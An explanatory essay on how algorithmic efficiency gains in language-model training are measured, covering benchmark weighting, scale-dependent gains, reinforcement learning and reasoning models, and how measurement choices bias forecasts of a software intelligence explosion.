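Researchers estimate gains in training efficiency by comparing how much computing an old method and a new one need to reach the same score. If the old method needs 100 units and the new one needs 20, efficiency has risen fivefold. Takeoff models represent this gain as a single number, but the number can depend on which test and what amount of computing researchers choose for the comparison.

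### Tenfold on coding, twofold on knowledge

Imagine a new training method that is especially good at teaching models to program. The figures below are invented.

| Test | Computing needed, old method | Computing needed, new method | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| General knowledge | 100 | 50 | 2 |

Both gains are correct, and an index that combines the two tests would give something in between. If both scores rise by the same number of points with each doubling of computing, the gain on the index is

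gain = 10^w × 2^(1−w)

where w is the weight of coding in the index. Equal weights give 4.5. A weight of 0.8 for coding gives 7.2, and a weight of 0.2 gives 2.8.

The gap widens as gains compound. After three years of such improvements, the total gain is 1,000-fold on coding, 8-fold on knowledge and 89-fold on the evenly weighted index. The resulting model would be much better at coding and much worse at general knowledge than one trained by the old method with 89 times as much computing, so a forecast based on "89 times the effective compute" would be wrong about both.

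### From loss to a capability index

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) measured efficiency by loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), so efficiency rose about 2.8-fold a year.

Ho and colleagues later used the capability scale behind the ECI instead of loss. Their equation is

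C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much extra computing helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in one generation share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from computing alone, a developer would have needed e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much each year.

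This sixfold figure is very uncertain, mainly because of k. Estimating k from Llama 2 gives a fourfold gain a year, while estimating it from Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. Extra computing power seems to have improved Llama 3.1 less, so the equation attributes more of the industry's progress to algorithms. Ho and colleagues put the full range at 1 to 50. Their central estimate also rose to ninefold when they tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones.

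Experiments can avoid some of these problems because researchers can change the method while keeping compute fixed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. They compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, since losses aren't comparable between models trained on different text. At 10^19 training operations, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

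The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so together they amount to about a 44-fold gain, or 1.9-fold a year. This is much slower than sixfold a year, but it doesn't refute the higher estimate, because Patel and Han used different tests, only public methods, and far less computing power than leading developers use.

### Gains that grow with scale

The halving every eight months compounds to a 22,000-fold gain in about a decade. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced it. They removed modern features from a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, and measured how much more computing it then needed. Most features cut the computing needed by less than half. Multiplying the separate savings predicted that the modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as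 an LSTM, the design that came before it, but the measured figure was 7.9.

Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, even with generous allowances for better data and other improvements they didn't test. Most of the rest seems to come from methods whose advantage grows with the amount of computing used. The transformer needed about 1/8 as much computing as the LSTM to reach an easy loss target, but 1/29 as much to reach a harder one.

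A small difference between two scaling laws can produce this pattern. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove is proportional to F^(−0.10) with the old method and F^(−0.13) with the new one, where F is training compute. To match the new method at compute F, the old method needs compute proportional to F^(0.13/0.10), or F^1.3. The efficiency gain is then proportional to F^0.3, so it doubles each time compute rises tenfold.

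| Computing used | Efficiency gain | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 40 |
| 100 | 8 | 800 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 16,000 |

A developer that measured a 2-fold gain in its smallest run and applied it to a run with 1,000 units of compute would expect an effective compute of 2,000, when the true figure is 16,000. A small company that read about the 16-fold gain and applied it to its own small runs would overestimate its effective compute. Effective compute is still physical compute times efficiency, but efficiency now depends on the scale of the run as well as the software.

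Gundlach and colleagues extend their measured trends to the amount of computing developers used in 2023 and estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the move from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. The experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so the estimate is a long extrapolation, and a slight error in the exponents would change it considerably.

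*Algorithmic progress in language models* concluded that changes in the exponents were negligible. But it relied on historical models, and their computing and algorithms improved together, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The later experiments are better evidence on this point, though they were small.

Scale also affects the measured speed of progress. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' examples, developers use the same improved transformer every year and increase only the amount of computing. Its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but it is always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so its growth rate against that baseline is zero. Using the 63% figure in a takeoff model would treat growth in computing as progress in software.

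Some gains may shrink with scale instead. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering of text matters less for large models, which can learn from lower-quality material. They also argue that better model designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, a benefit that a comparison at equal computing doesn't capture.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the usual formula, in which capability is efficiency multiplied by training compute, misspecified. It offers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms raise capability only as far as the available training compute allows. A company could not then use most of a huge algorithmic improvement until it had more compute. The truth is probably between the two formulas, since Gundlach and colleagues found that many smaller improvements work about equally well at every scale they tested.

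### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

These estimates mostly concern pretraining, but leading developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning and reasoning models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published losses for the company's models since 2023. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

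Kaplan compares these losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese report on the article, Kaplan concludes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, adds that Anthropic later clarified that this total includes reinforcement learning.

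Kaplan's conclusion is stronger than Ho and colleagues' central estimate, in which better algorithms contributed about 0.3 of the 0.55 units that the best models gained each year. But Ho and colleagues gave a range of 0.1 to 0.5 for that contribution, so the two are compatible. Computing is still important under either result. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers also need it for experiments and for generating training data. A model can need little computing to train partly because its developer already used a lot to find the right method.

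How large the algorithmic gains look depends on the measure. The report gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four but only the third-best index score. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet their index scores are 22 points apart. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that difference to reinforcement learning.

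We can convert the gap between GPT-4o and o3 into an efficiency gain. On Ho and colleagues' original scale, o3 at high reasoning effort is 0.74 units ahead of GPT-4o. With k at 0.168, GPT-4o's method would have needed e^(0.74/0.168), or about 80, times as much compute to close the gap. The k values from different Llama generations give multiples from about 40 to almost 500. Measured by pretraining loss, the efficiency gain is close to zero.

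Even the figure of 80 isn't purely a gain in efficiency, because it leaves out any extra compute OpenAI spent on reinforcement learning. It also leaves out the cost of running the model. Gundlach and colleagues, who exclude reasoning models from their analysis, cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning was equivalent to increasing pretraining compute about tenfold, but made models considerably more expensive to run.

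That extra computing matters for a software explosion, in which the same chips have to run the AI researchers. If a reasoning model uses ten times as much computing per task, chips that once ran 1,000 AI researchers can run only 100. This is a tenfold loss of efficiency on work that the old model could already do. The same figure doesn't apply to problems that the old model could never solve, because even 1,000 copies of it could not replace one copy of the new model there.

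Loss also depends on the text used to measure it. OpenAI used its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The ECI did not speed up nearly as much, according to 机器之心. A forecaster who relied on OpenAI's loss would therefore see a much sharper acceleration than one who relied on the ECI.

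### When is a rough average good enough?

A forecaster could accept all this and still use one efficiency figure. Ho and colleagues know that a single number can't fully describe a model's capabilities, but they chose the simplest method to see whether it would be informative. Its results broadly agree with earlier work. Past gains already include the effects of scale and specialisation, so their average should be good enough for predicting the next year or two if developers keep adding computing power at the usual rate and working on a similar mix of tasks.

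A software explosion would break the first of these conditions, because efficiency would rise quickly while computing power stayed nearly fixed. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains how this biases the estimates. In a hypothetical example, a company trains one model with 1 × 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10 × 10^25 to match the newer model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. But if the company had used its 2026 methods with only 1 × 10^25 operations, the 2025 methods could have matched the result with 2.5 × 10^25, so the gain at constant computing power is only 2.5-fold.

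Measured as a growth rate, a 2.5-fold gain is about 76% of a 3.3-fold gain. In the earlier worked case of the growth equation, returns to research were 1.25, and progress accelerated if they were above 1. The smaller gain would lower those returns to about 0.95, so progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

Davidson expects the real correction to be small, because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, when computing has had little time to grow. If the extra gain from scale is proportional to the growth in computing, measuring four times a year cuts the bias to about a quarter, and returns fall only from 1.25 to about 1.16. The size of the correction could therefore depend on how companies measure progress internally, and Davidson asks them to publish the data needed to check.

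More frequent measurement would not help with methods that researchers can discover only at a larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm could seem only modestly useful, or even harmful, in small experiments and still be valuable in large ones. Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) accepts that if many advances are of this kind, progress might be much slower without growth in training compute. However, it takes METR's finding of no foreseeable bottlenecks as evidence against this.

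An average also fails when a job needs every skill. Suppose an AI research project uses 50 units of computing on coding and 50 on work that requires general knowledge. Each year, running the AI becomes ten times as efficient for coding but only twice as efficient for the knowledge work. The project needs 100 units at first, 30 after one year, 13 after two and 6.3 after three. Its yearly gain falls from 3.3-fold to 2.3-fold and then 2.1-fold, even though efficiency at each kind of work keeps improving at the same rate. A forecaster who extended the first year's figure would expect a 37-fold gain after three years, but the actual gain would be 16-fold.
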